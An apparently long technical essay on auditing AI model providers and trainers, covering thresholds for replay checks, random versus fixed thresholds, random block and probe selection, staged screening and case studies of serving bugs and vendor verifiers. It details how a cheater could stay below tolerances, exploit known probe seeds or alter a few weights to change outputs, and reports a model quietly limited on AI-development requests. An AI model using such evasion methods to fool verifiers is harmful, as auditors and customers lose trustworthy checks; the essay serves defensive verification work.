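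The next table compares this rule with the original constant and with the best constant that rejects none of the honest claims. Alimoğlu found the best constant, 0.437, by using the test results themselves, which a real verifier wouldn't have. All the figures use five re-executions.

| Claims | Rejected at 0.608 | Rejected at 0.437 | Rejected by the per-execution threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
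| Fabricated answer to the same question | 2 of 29 | 9 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| Fabrication aimed at the constant | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Fabrication aimed at the per-execution rule | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Knowing the constant threshold of 0.608 didn't noticeably help the opponent, because it was so loose that a fabrication made without targeting it already passed. The per-execution threshold did better even against an opponent who knew the rule, mostly because it was tighter. In 8 of the 11 detections, the claim would have failed even if the opponent had known the exact threshold in advance. The other three depended on the verifier drawing its re-executions after the opponent had committed to an answer. An opponent who could decline to submit when it expected to fail fared better, with 6 of 10 claims detected.

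These are small samples from one synthetic workflow. With no rejections among 15 honest claims, the false accusation rate could be as high as 18%. The per-execution rule needs enough re-executions to estimate the spread. With three, it rejected 3 of the 15 honest claims, because three answers give only three distances and the spread estimated from them was often too small. Alimoğlu evaluated the rule on stored data and did not use it in the running protocol.

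Some fabrications pass both rules because the distance does not measure factual accuracy. One answer reversed the order and the dates of two Civil War battles but was only 0.115 from a correct answer, since both texts were about the same battles. Any threshold low enough to reject such fabrications would also reject many honest answers, so the verifier would need a statistic that depends on whether the facts are right.

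A guarantee that doesn't depend on the threshold can hide the same problem. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes replaying 50 prompts for each of an AI agent's skills (types of task it performs with tools). If all 50 pass, an opponent's model can differ detectably on at most about 9% of prompts, with 99% confidence, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound. According to the paper, this bound doesn't depend on the threshold. But it only limits how often the opponent's answers cross the threshold, not what they contain when they stay below it. If the verifier doubled the threshold, the 9% bound would still hold, but the opponent could change the answers more without being detected.

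### More permitted environments, more room

Under a composite null hypothesis, a test must tolerate as much variation as the noisiest honest case produces. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) measured how much this weakens checks of model files. Many people run models on their own computers from compressed GGUF files, which a third party makes from the developer's full-precision weights. A verifier can repeat the compression and compare the files, but honest conversions of the same model can differ because different processors and compilers round differently when they search for the best compression settings.

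Liu and Tsai compared 4-bit files of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from several pairs of environments. They counted the weights that differed by more than a tenth of the standard deviation of the weights in their part of the model. By this measure, two builds of the program on one ARM-based machine differed in 0.018% of the weights, and an x86 build differed from the reference in 0.13 to 0.19%. A verifier who doesn't know which environment the publisher used has to accept files from any of them, so Liu and Tsai set the threshold at 0.19%, the largest value among the five honest pairs.

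Liu and Tsai then added randomly placed changes to the files. When the verifier knew the pair of environments, about 200,000 changed weights could go unnoticed. When it had to allow for all five pairs, the number rose to about two million, or 0.2% of the weights. Allowing another environment with larger honest differences would raise it further. Honest files could also exceed the threshold, since a sixth honest pair from the same population as the first five would have a one in six chance of exceeding their maximum. The rule did pass the one published file that Liu and Tsai had kept aside.

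The number of changed weights is a poor measure of harm, though. An opponent who chose which weights to change, rather than picking them at random, could hide about 4.7 million changes, but these were the smallest changes available. An opponent with a specific aim needed very few changes. In two of three trials, Liu and Tsai made the model choose a different next word while staying below all their statistical thresholds. They therefore treat the statistics as a description of the risk and recommend requiring an exact match.

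Requiring an exact match gives a cheater no room below a threshold, because changing any weight changes the file. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting made the 4-bit files identical across the pairs of processors and compilers they tested. The model's prediction error rose by only 0.06%, which was within measurement noise. They also reproduced seven of eight files that other people had published in four repositories, bit for bit on an x86 machine, after working out two settings missing from the publisher's descriptions. The eighth file came from an older release, and none of the six builds they tried reproduced it.

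A verifier usually can't look up these settings. Liu and Tsai checked 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories, and none recorded the compiler, processor type and rounding settings used to produce its files. Until publishers record them, a verifier has to guess the environment or accept the wider tolerance.

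## Do random or secret thresholds help?

A cheater who knows the threshold can stay just below it, so a verifier might vary the threshold between audits or keep it secret. Varying it can sharply reduce what the cheater gains if the cheater can set its own final score, but it weakens the test if the cheater can only raise the average score and must accept whatever noise follows.

### When one fixed threshold is best

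Suppose that cheating raises a score by Δ standard deviations on average, and that the cheater can't predict the noise, for instance because it comes from the verifier's own replay. If the noise follows a bell curve, a score of x has the likelihood ratio

LR(x) = exp(Δx − Δ²/2)

For any positive Δ, this ratio rises with x. Statisticians call the property a monotone likelihood ratio.

Neyman and Pearson's most powerful test, which flags the highest likelihood ratios, therefore flags the highest scores for every shift size Δ, so the same threshold is always best. Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin proved the general version in 1956.

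A random threshold can't do better than a fixed one, because it only gives each score some probability of being flagged, and the Neyman-Pearson result covers such rules too. At a false accusation rate of 0.1%, the fixed threshold is 3.09. If a verifier instead uses a threshold of 2.5 in one audit out of ten, it must raise the threshold to 3.34 in the other nine to keep the overall rate at 0.1%.

| Average shift (standard deviations) | Power with the fixed threshold | Power with the random threshold |
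|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48% | 0.43% |
| 1.5 | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| 3.09 | 50% | 43% |
| 4.5 | 92% | 89% |

For any shift the cheater chooses, the random rule is less likely to detect it than the fixed threshold is. The fixed threshold is therefore better even when the cheater knows it.

Randomness has one small use, when the score is a count and no whole-number threshold gives exactly the intended false-positive rate. In the invented audit of atypical answers, the available rates were 1.7% and 5.3%. Flagging every count of six or more, and a random 93% of counts of five, would give exactly 5% and raise power from 93% to 97%. But two providers with identical results could then receive different verdicts, and few auditors would want to defend that for four percentage points of power.

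### When the cheater can set its own score

The fixed threshold loses its advantage when the cheater can compute its final score before submitting. Scale the score so that the verifier never accepts anything above 1. Suppose that passing with a score of x is worth x to the cheater, and that a flagged cheater gains nothing and pays a penalty L. Let F(x) be the probability that the threshold drawn for this audit lies below x. The cheater then expects

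x × (1 − F(x)) − L × F(x)

The verifier can choose F so that this equals the same amount v for every score between v and 1. Solving for F gives

F(x) = (x − v) / (x + L)

F is zero below v, and the probability left over at x = 1 goes to a threshold of exactly 1. The cheater is indifferent between all scores from v to 1, and no score gives it a payoff above v.

If L = 9 and v = 0.5, then F(1) = 0.5/10, so the verifier uses a threshold between 0.5 and 1 in 5% of audits and a threshold of 1 in the rest. A cheater who submits a score of 1 passes 95% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. A cheater who submits 0.6 is caught about 1% of the time and has the same expected payoff. Lowering the threshold in 5% of audits therefore halves the cheater's best expected payoff, from 1 to 0.5.

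This also leads to more false accusations against honest providers. The table compares the random rule with several alternatives, assuming that the noise in an honest provider's score follows a bell curve and that a score of 1 equals 4 standard deviations of that noise.

| Threshold | Cheater's best payoff | Honest providers flagged per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| Drawn from F (below 1 in 5% of audits) | 0.50 | 2.5 |
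| 0.5 in 5% of audits, otherwise 1 | 0.50 | 12 |
| Always 0.87 | 0.87 | 2.5 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 228 |

Drawing the threshold from F raises the false accusation rate about eightfold. A fixed threshold with the same false accusation rate would be about 0.87 and give the cheater a payoff of 0.87. A fixed threshold that halved the payoff would flag 2.3% of honest providers, about 90 times as many as the random rule. The shape of F also matters. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 in 5% of audits limits the cheater as well as F does but flags nearly five times as many honest providers.

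If 1% of providers cheat and the verifier loses what the cheater gains, halving the cheater's gain saves the verifier an average of 0.005 times the largest possible gain per audit. The eightfold increase in false accusations adds about 2.2 per 10,000 audits, so it is worthwhile if one false accusation does less harm than losing about 23 times the largest possible gain.

The calculation assumes that the cheater knows F but not the draw, controls its score exactly and cares only about its average payoff. If the verifier's replay adds noise, the cheater already has to keep some distance from a fixed threshold, so a random one helps less. The penalty also has to be collectable. With L = 1 instead of 9, holding the cheater to 0.5 requires a lower threshold in 25% of audits, and the false accusation rate rises to 13 per 10,000. The false accusation rates also depend on the bell curve being accurate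 out to 4 standard deviations, and checking that would take tens of thousands of honest runs.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the gain from tampering rises in proportion to the score. Liu and Tsai changed a model's next word by altering a few of its weights. A random threshold would do little against this kind of tampering, because the harm barely changes the score.

The formula above comes from *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021), which studies the same problem in spam, fraud and intrusion detection. The attacker gains one amount if it escapes detection and another, possibly negative, if it doesn't. The paper shows that with those two amounts in place of x and −L, the formula gives the fewest false alarms of any rule that limits the attacker to a given payoff. If there are several types of attacker, the verifier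 computes the detection probability needed for each type and uses the highest. To apply the rule, the verifier draws a single random number u between 0 and 1 and flags a score x if F(x) is at least u.

They illustrate the rule with 284,807 card payments, assuming that a fraudster gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. When blocking a valid payment costs the bank 0.6% of its amount, the rule blocks a €700 payment about 90% of the time, so a fraudster gains about €70 on average. When it costs 7.4%, the rule blocks the same payment about 10% of the time, and the average gain rises to about €630. A bank that loses more from false alarms therefore has to let fraudsters gain more.

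A provider that serves a cheaper model often keeps the savings even if an audit later exposes it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models this case, with an attacker that keeps its reward but loses a fixed amount if detected. In the notation above, F becomes (x − v)/L, and the verifier needs a lower threshold in 5.6% of audits instead of 5%. The paper also explains why no fixed rule is stable in most such games. If the defender always used one rule, the attacker would choose an attack that just avoids it, and if the attacker always did one thing, the defender would adjust its rule to catch it. The model assumes the same detection cost for every attack, and the researchers note that this is wrong for tax audits, where the fine depends on the amount hidden. It would also be wrong for a contract that makes the provider return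 the savings.

**When scores add up.** A random threshold is less useful when the verifier has many scores from the same provider. Over 100 audits, a cheater can gain 100 against a fixed threshold of 1, and a random threshold reduces that to 50. A running total with a false accusation rate of 0.1% limits the cheater to about 31 standard deviations over the whole series, or less than 8 in these units. Random thresholds are therefore better suited to single decisions, such as accepting one training run, or to scores that share too much noise for a running total to help.

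The verifier also has to follow its own random rule. If the cheater responds to the random threshold by submitting 0.5, the verifier could stop using low thresholds, avoiding the extra false accusations and losing nothing in the short term. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) proves a similar result for decisions where people can spend effort or money to alter the features they are judged on. If a published random rule beats the best fixed one, the decision-maker would prefer to depart from it. In the model of Dritsoula and colleagues, the random rule is stable only because the attacker also randomizes in a way that leaves the defender nothing to gain from changing its rule. A verifier shouldn't count on that, but it can make its promise to follow the rule credible by committing to each draw before the audit.

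### Random selection of steps

A verifier can randomize the cutoff, the steps it checks, or the statistic or projection it uses to condense a large result into a few numbers. A random cutoff reduces the benefit of pushing errors right up to the tolerance. Choosing steps at random prevents a trainer from working honestly only on the steps that will be checked. A random statistic or projection prevents a cheater from shaping its errors to avoid detection.

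The scheme of Jin and colleagues, called AFTUNE, relies on a random choice of steps. If the provider altered k of the N blocks into which the scheme divides a training run, and the client then picks n blocks at random, the probability that none of the altered blocks is among them is

P(missed) = (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next pick also lands on an unaltered block. In an example from Jin and colleagues, 100 of 1,000 blocks were altered and the client checks 10 blocks (1%). The ten fractions multiply to 0.347, so the client finds at least one altered block about 65% of the time. The usual shortcut, 1 − (1 − n/N)^k, gives 63%.

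Detection depends mainly on how many blocks the tampering needs:

| Altered blocks (of 1,000) | Detection with 10 blocks checked | Detection with 50 blocks checked | Blocks to check for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | about 260 |
| 100 | 65% | over 99% | about 30 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that a cheating provider's best strategy against random checks is to concentrate its changes in as few blocks as possible. A provider that skips work has to alter many blocks to save much money, so checking a small random sample can make skipping unprofitable, as in the scheme of Zhao and colleagues. But a provider that wants to plant one harmful change may need to alter only a few blocks. For that case, Jin and colleagues suggest concentrating the checks where a particular kind of tampering has to appear. For example, a client who fears that the provider has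 poisoned the data could check the block that takes in the data at each training step.

The formula also assumes that checking an altered block always exposes it. If a check exposes an altered block only half the time, detection in the example falls from 65% to about 40%. If the changes in each block stay within the tolerance, detection falls to the false accusation rate, however the client picks the blocks. Random selection therefore can't replace the cumulative tests that limit small deviations.

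The verifier must wait until the trainer has committed to its log before choosing what to check. If the trainer knew which ten blocks the client would check, it could compute only those ten honestly, and detection would fall from 65% to zero. A selection rule that anyone can compute from the log is nearly as bad. In proof-of-learning, the verifier replays the segments with the largest weight changes, which the trainer can identify from its own log. Those segments are still worth replaying, but the verifier should add others chosen at random after the commitment.

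Jin and colleagues distinguish between checking after training has finished, when all the commitments have been made, and checking during training. If the client checks during training, the provider can observe when the protected part of its own machine is busy, estimate how often and sometimes where the client looks, and tamper more when checks seem rare. They recommend waiting until the end where possible, and otherwise changing the sampling pattern often or picking blocks uniformly.

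*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order for model answers. The provider commits to the intermediate results of a computation, then reveals only a few of them, along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. Producing a proof this way took milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof, but the check is more likely to miss fraud on any one query. Repeated queries make up for that. If each query had only a 5% chance of exposing a swapped model, 90 independent queries would expose it 99% of the time. In experiments on an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion weights, the method detected several natural ways of faking the intermediate results.

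### Random statistics and projections

A verifier with two statistics that respond to different kinds of tampering should usually compute both rather than pick one at random for each audit. Suppose tampering moves one statistic by 5 standard deviations and doesn't affect the other. A verifier that picks one at random, with a threshold of 3.09, catches the tampering about 49% of the time. A verifier that computes both, with the threshold raised to 3.29 to keep the same false accusation rate, catches it about 96% of the time. Picking at random makes sense only if computing both would take too much compute.

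That is the situation with large matrix products, which make up most of the work in a neural network. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, check them with a classic shortcut. To test whether C = A × B, the verifier draws a random vector x, called a probe, and compares A × (B × x) with C × x. For n × n matrices, this takes work proportional to n² instead of n³. In exact arithmetic, a wrong C passes a single probe at most half the time, so it passes eight independent probes with probability at most 1/256. Real products contain rounding errors, so Alpay and Başaran accept differences up to three times the largest they measured on correct products.

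Alpay and Başaran published the seed that generates the probes so that anyone could recheck the record offline. A dishonest producer could therefore know the probes before writing down its result. If the producer doesn't know the probes, the tolerance limits the error it can hide to 0.1% of the output for 16-bit numbers and 0.5% for 8-bit numbers on an H200 GPU. If it does know them, the error has no limit, because a few probes measure only a few directions and can't detect an error confined to the others. Alpay and Başaran altered a product by 50% of its size in this way. The check measured a difference of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which was within the tolerance, and accepted the altered product.

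More witnesses did not help. When four devices that otherwise agreed bit for bit were given the same error, the check accepted all four results, and the devices still agreed with one another. The solution was to derive the probes from a cryptographic hash of the claimed output, so that changing the output also changes the probes. The difference for the altered product then rose to 0.64, and the verifier rejected it on all four devices. Nobody has to keep a secret, because the probes don't exist until the output is fixed.

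Using a hash to choose what to check works well only if the probability of a miss is tiny, because a producer who can compute the hash privately can try many slightly different outputs and submit one that passes. If each attempt had a 1/256 chance of passing, at least one of 1,000 attempts would pass with 98% probability. With 40 probes, each attempt's chance is at most about one in a trillion, so 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. Choosing training blocks this way is much riskier. If a hash of the log chose the ten blocks in Jin and colleagues' example, 35% of possible logs would escape detection, and a trainer who could easily vary its log would need about three attempts on average. For checks that miss this often, the random numbers should come from the verifier or a public source after the trainer has submitted its log.

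### Committing to a public threshold

The *Game of Coding*, a line of research on networks of paid volunteers, assumes that the threshold can't be secret. In *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2026), a data collector sends the same computation to two workers, one honest and one dishonest, without knowing which is which. The honest worker's answer is off by at most Δ. If the two answers differ by no more than η × Δ, the collector accepts them and uses their average. This rule runs as a smart contract, whose code anyone can read, so the collector has to commit to η before the dishonest worker responds.

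The dishonest worker wants to make the average as wrong as possible, but it gets paid and influences the result only if the collector accepts. The collector wants to get a result and wants it to be accurate. A looser threshold can therefore be better, because a strict one may push the dishonest worker to attempt large errors even if they are often rejected.

Suppose each answer is a single number and the honest error is spread evenly between −Δ and Δ. The dishonest worker needs the accepted average to have a root-mean-square error of Δ, and otherwise wants its answer accepted as often as possible. With η = 2, the smallest threshold that two honest workers always meet, it has to shift its answer by about 1.64Δ, and the collector accepts 68% of the time. With η = 3, it shifts its answer by about 1.91Δ, and the collector always accepts. The root-mean-square error is Δ in both cases, so the collector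 gets 47% more results with no loss of accuracy. The looser threshold could do more harm against a worker that needs a larger error, because the worst possible error in an accepted average is (1 + η/2) × Δ, which rises from 2Δ to 2.5Δ.

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues find the best threshold in two stages. First, for each η and each acceptance probability, they calculate the largest error a dishonest worker could cause, which doesn't depend on what either side wants. Then they find which combination the worker would prefer for each η, and choose the η that leaves the collector best off. They say earlier work in the series showed that an opponent gains nothing by posing as many workers at once.

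All this assumes that the cheater's error doesn't depend on the true answer, but a cheater could look at the answer and tailor its error to it. Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise*, prove that this brings no advantage. For every strategy that adapts to the answer, there is one that doesn't and has exactly the same acceptance probability and average squared error. The proof requires that the cheater can't see the honest worker's noise. The same condition made a fixed threshold sufficient under the Karlin-Rubin theorem and gave the per-execution threshold in Alimoğlu's experiments some of its power.

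The collector also has to know what the dishonest worker wants. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (Akbarinodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) drops this assumption. The collector announces several thresholds in turn, counts how often it accepts under each, and infers the error from the known relation between acceptance and error. It then keeps the threshold that worked best. The basic method takes about 119,000 rounds to guarantee a result within 0.1 of the best with 95% confidence, if the collector's utility changes by at most one unit per unit of threshold or of acceptance probability and the thresholds span one unit. The researchers suggest dropping unpromising thresholds early to save some rounds.

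The method also assumes that the opponent maximizes its gain in each round without planning ahead. A patient opponent could behave well while the collector tries a loose threshold, so that the collector adopts it, and exploit it afterwards.

These results support publishing the threshold, but they don't justify accusing anyone. When two answers differ by too much, the collector rejects both without learning which worker was dishonest.

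### Secrecy and the accused

Every verdict reveals information about a secret threshold, which undermines its apparent advantage of offering the benefits of a random threshold without the extra false accusations. If the threshold never changes and a provider can control its score, the provider can locate the threshold to within about a thousandth of the possible range in ten verdicts, because each verdict can halve the remaining range. Several providers, or one with several accounts, can share the verdicts and the consequences of being flagged. A threshold drawn afresh for each audit avoids this weakness because past verdicts reveal at most the distribution F, and the formula for F already assumes that the cheater knows it.

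The verifier's employees, contractors and former staff may also know a secret rule. In the example with L = 9, a cheater who learned each draw in advance could expect a payoff of 0.99 instead of 0.50, because it would go right up to the threshold every time. That cheater would face no risk, while honest providers would still face the eightfold rate of false accusations. The same applies to a secret list of steps or prompts.

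The strongest objection to a secret threshold is that an accused provider can't check it. The provider can't work out how often the test flags honest services like its own, or show that the threshold was too strict for its type of GPU. It also can't tell whether the verifier lowered the threshold after seeing the score, which would make the stated false accusation rate wrong. An honest provider has more use for this information than a cheater, who can learn much of it from verdicts anyway.

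The verifier can meet most of this objection by committing to the rule before the audit and revealing it after the verdict. It draws the threshold, combines it with a long random string, and publishes a hash of the two. Without the string, a cheater could hash every plausible threshold, of which there may be only a few hundred, and find the match. After the verdict, the verifier reveals the threshold and the string, and anyone, including the accused, can recompute the hash to confirm that the verifier set the threshold before computing the score. The verifier can commit to its choice of statistic in the same way. It can also commit to a list of blocks, as long as the trainer submits its log before the verifier reveals the list.

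A commitment shows that the verifier didn't change the draw, but not that the draw was random. A biased verifier could commit to a low threshold for a particular company. To prevent this, both sides can contribute to the draw. The verifier commits to a secret number, the provider submits its work together with a number of its own, and the two numbers combined determine the threshold. Neither side can steer the result, as long as a verifier that refuses to reveal its number has to drop the case.

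The verifier can also publish F and hide only the draw. In the example, this doesn't help the cheater, whose payoff is 0.50 at every score from 0.5 to 1 even if it knows F exactly. The same holds in Roussillon and Loiseau's more general game, where the best random rule is the one that limits the worst-case damage, so it remains the best even if the attacker can study it first. Publishing F lets providers compute their own risk of a false accusation. They can also check over time that the draws match F, if the verifier reveals the draw for every audit, not only those that ended in a flag. If F sets a lower threshold 5% of the time, 1,000 audits should produce about 50 low draws, and 80 would be more than four standard deviations above that.

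Even if every draw is honest, a random cutoff can treat providers with identical scores differently. A provider with a score of 0.8 has a 3% chance of being flagged under F, so of 100 honest providers with that score, about three would be accused on the same evidence that cleared the other 97. Random steps and random probes don't create this problem to the same extent, since the tolerance is the same for everyone and a flagged provider can't point to another whose identical result passed. The provider can also repeat the computation on the chosen block or probe to check its result. Where possible, the verifier should therefore randomize what it checks and keep the cutoff fixed and public. It should use a random cutoff only when a cheater can predict its score exactly and the verifier has no further scores to add to it.

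## What should happen after a trainer or provider is flagged?

Even a correct flag doesn't identify the cause of the difference. Four innocent explanations, all found in two well-documented cases, are still possible: a bug in the serving software, a wrong chat template (the format that turns a conversation into the single text a model reads), an undocumented setting, and a fault in the verifier's reference.

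### Anthropic's bugs and what followed

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Some suspected deliberate throttling or a switch to quantized copies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints about declining Claude code*. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) instead attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs. A routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters mentioned earlier. A separate compiler bug dropped the most likely tokens, although Karvonen and colleagues describe these last two faults as a single bug.

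To an outside auditor, the routing error would look just like a gateway that sends a few requests to a worse model. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Suppose half of the misrouted answers were recognizably atypical and normal answers almost never were. An auditor would then need about 750 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one atypical answer at the lower rate, and about 37 at the higher rate. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so one auditor could correctly find a badly degraded service while another correctly found nothing wrong.

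The timing would also have looked suspicious. A routine change to load balancing sharply increased the share of misrouted requests after 29 August, and users expect throttling to cause degradation that varies with load.

In spring 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about its coding product, Claude Code, to two deliberate changes and a bug. It had lowered the default reasoning effort and added a system-prompt line that limited the length of answers, while the bug kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the API was unaffected. An auditor replaying API answers would therefore have passed the company, although customers were right that the product had got worse.

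The same post states that Anthropic never intentionally degrades its models. Two months later, the company apologised for limiting its Claude Fable 5 model, without telling users, when they used it to develop AI models. According to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*, it promised that flagged requests would from then on visibly fall back to an older model. In November 2026, an Anthropic representative again denied that the company degrades answers about AI research at serving time, except in Fable 5's first two days, according to РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a Ukrainian news report. An auditor should consider a provider's denial but still test it.

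### Moonshot's checks on other companies

Moonshot AI develops the open-weight Kimi models and publishes comparisons of the companies that serve them, so customers can choose by performance as well as price and speed. Its K2 Vendor Verifier sends the same prompts to each vendor and compares their replies with those from Moonshot's own API. It checks when the model calls a tool and what the call contains, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. Karvonen and colleagues cite vendors that reached only 61 to 72% similarity. Scores that low look like evidence that a vendor is serving a cheaper model.

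A flagged provider may be serving the right weights with faulty software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run the published Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, a widely used serving program. Out of 4,000 requests, his setup produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's API. vLLM was dropping a template setting that marks the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. It also inserted a stray piece of code into the prompt wherever an earlier message was empty, and it discarded tool calls whose labels departed slightly from the expected format. After he and Moonshot's engineers corrected the template, the same weights produced about 1,000 valid calls.

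More than 300 calls still failed, partly because the reference, Moonshot's API, included software that vLLM lacked. This software prevents the model from calling tools that the request didn't list and rewrites old tool labels before the model sees them. A vendor that ran the published weights perfectly but without this software would still have differed from the reference.

Moonshot has since released a broader suite alongside its K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of user-reported anomalies to wrong decoding settings. The suite therefore checks that a vendor enforces the required temperature and related settings before running the benchmarks, which take about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. Moonshot also gives vendors early access to test models, helps the developers of serving programs fix the causes of anomalies, and has promised a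 public leaderboard.

Vendors have responded in different ways. Fireworks claims in *The Benchmark Gap* that it matches Moonshot's API on the suite for the earlier K2.5 model. But it lets customers change the temperature, which Moonshot's suite treats as fixed, because developers expect to be able to. Fireworks also reports that an overloaded gateway returned empty answers marked as successful on launch day. An auditor who scored those as the model's output would have mistaken a gateway problem for a problem with the model.

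Moonshot also has a commercial interest, because it sells its own API in competition with the vendors it grades. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), which announces one version of the verifier, also promotes that API's better tool calling. An accusation should not rely on a competitor's endpoint as its only reference, although this conflict of interest doesn't make the results wrong.

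### Screen, confirm, re-execute

Testing in stages lets a verifier avoid both testing every provider thoroughly and accusing any of them on weak evidence. The verifier first screens every provider with a test that uses few resources. It then retests the flagged providers on new data, using a threshold fixed before collecting that data. If a provider fails the second test, the next step is to re-execute its computation on matched hardware.

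If the stages are independent, their false accusation rates multiply. A screen with a 5% rate followed by a confirmation test with a 1% rate wrongly flags 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% of honest providers. The table shows the results for 10,000 endpoints, 100 of them run by cheating providers, assuming that the screen catches 90% of the cheats and the confirmation test catches 95% of those that reach it.

| | Honest endpoints remaining | Cheats remaining | Share that cheat |
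|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| After the screen | 495 | 90 | 15% |
| After the confirmation | 5 | 86 | 95% |

If the screen takes 200 requests and the confirmation 2,000, the audit uses about 3.2 million requests, compared with 20 million for giving everyone the longer test. The audit's power is the product of the two tests' powers, so it catches 86% of cheats. The screen should therefore be sensitive, even if it raises many false alarms, because the confirmation can't catch a cheat that the screen missed.

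The data must be new because an honest provider that fails the screen has usually had an unlucky sample. If the verifier adds an equal number of new tokens and tests the old and new ones together at the 1% level, the unlucky sample counts in both tests. The combined false accusation rate is then about 0.6%, instead of 0.05% when only the new tokens are tested.

It is also best to finish collecting the confirmation data before contacting the provider. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure scored 80% on a mathematics test of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model, while six other providers scored 93.3%. A Microsoft engineer replied that old vLLM code had ignored the requested reasoning effort, and that Azure had already fixed it on all its servers. An auditor who started the confirmation after that reply would have been testing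 the corrected service.

To confirm a flag against a trainer, the verifier has to replay the flagged segment again on another machine. Tampering may affect only one segment of the run, so replaying other segments could clear a guilty trainer. The two tests are not independent, though, because the noise from the trainer's own run is the same in both. If that noise makes up half of the variance, the combined false accusation rate is about 0.36%, seven times the product of the two tests' individual rates.

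### When the rates don't multiply

A shared reference breaks the multiplication in the same way, and the damage can be much larger. Suppose that in 2% of audits the verifier has built the reference with the wrong template, and that every honest provider then fails both stages. The combined false accusation rate is

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.0005 ≈ 2.05%

which is 41 times the advertised 0.05%. In the table above, about 203 honest endpoints would be left after the confirmation instead of 5, and only 30% of the accused would be cheats. A third or fourth stage with the same reference can't bring the rate below 2%, and larger samples make the wrong result look more certain.

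If somebody else builds the second reference from scratch, and it has its own 2% chance of a fault, the combined rate falls to about 0.2%, provided the two references fail for unrelated reasons. If both builders copy the same broken template, both references will have the same fault.

The product can also be wrong when the reference is right. As in repeated monthly audits, an honest provider with an unusual setting tends to fail every time, so the confirmation doesn't clear it. The verifier can rely on the product only if each stage keeps to its limit for every configuration that counts as honest, not just on average.

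Controls catch many of these faults with little effort. In each stage, the verifier should run the same test on an endpoint it knows to be honest, preferably one running different software, and on a deliberately altered copy of the model. If the honest control fails, the audit is void. The verifier should also suspect the audit if most providers of one model fail, since a bad reference is a simpler explanation than widespread cheating.

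The last stage removes the remaining differences one at a time. The provider discloses its GPU type, software version, template and settings, and the verifier reproduces them. The engineer who debugged Kimi K2 did something similar when he formatted the prompts himself and sent them to a lower-level endpoint that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that the template handling was at fault and not the weights. For a computation too large to compare as a whole, *TAO* repeatedly splits the disputed part until a single operation is left to check.

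### The indeterminate verdict

A verifier that can only flag or pass will often have to claim more than the evidence supports. A third verdict, indeterminate, covers cases where the evidence rules out neither honest service nor the suspected tampering. For example, suppose the token test allows a margin of 0.01 standard deviations for honest differences, and the suspected tampering would cause a shift of 0.05. The verifier can flag the provider only if the average shift is too large for an honest provider at the margin, with a false accusation rate of 0.1%. It can clear the provider only if the average shift is too small for the suspected tampering, with a 5% chance of missing fraud.

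| Tokens | Clear the provider below | Flag the provider above |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.017 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.041 |
| 14,000 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

With 2,500 tokens, any average between 0.017 and 0.072 is indeterminate. This range disappears at about 14,000 tokens, the sample size calculated earlier for the same margin. With far more tokens, an average of 0.03 can show that the service differs from the reference, but by less than the suspected tampering would cause. The verifier should then report a small deviation of unknown origin.

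More data can't always resolve an indeterminate verdict. The verdict should also be indeterminate when a control fails, when the provider's hardware or settings fall outside the calibration set, when the service changed between the screen and the confirmation, or when the test has no power against the suspected substitute. A confirmation that doesn't reproduce the screen's result clears the provider only if it had enough power to detect a deviation of the size the screen suggested.

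A provider can act on a suspected fault without confirming it. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 after extensive investigation, but they removed the suspect code from that model anyway because the precaution had little downside. Other disputes stay unresolved. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* reports that when users complained about Claude in August 2024, Anthropic said it had changed nothing and asked for replicable examples. Neither side produced evidence that could settle the question.

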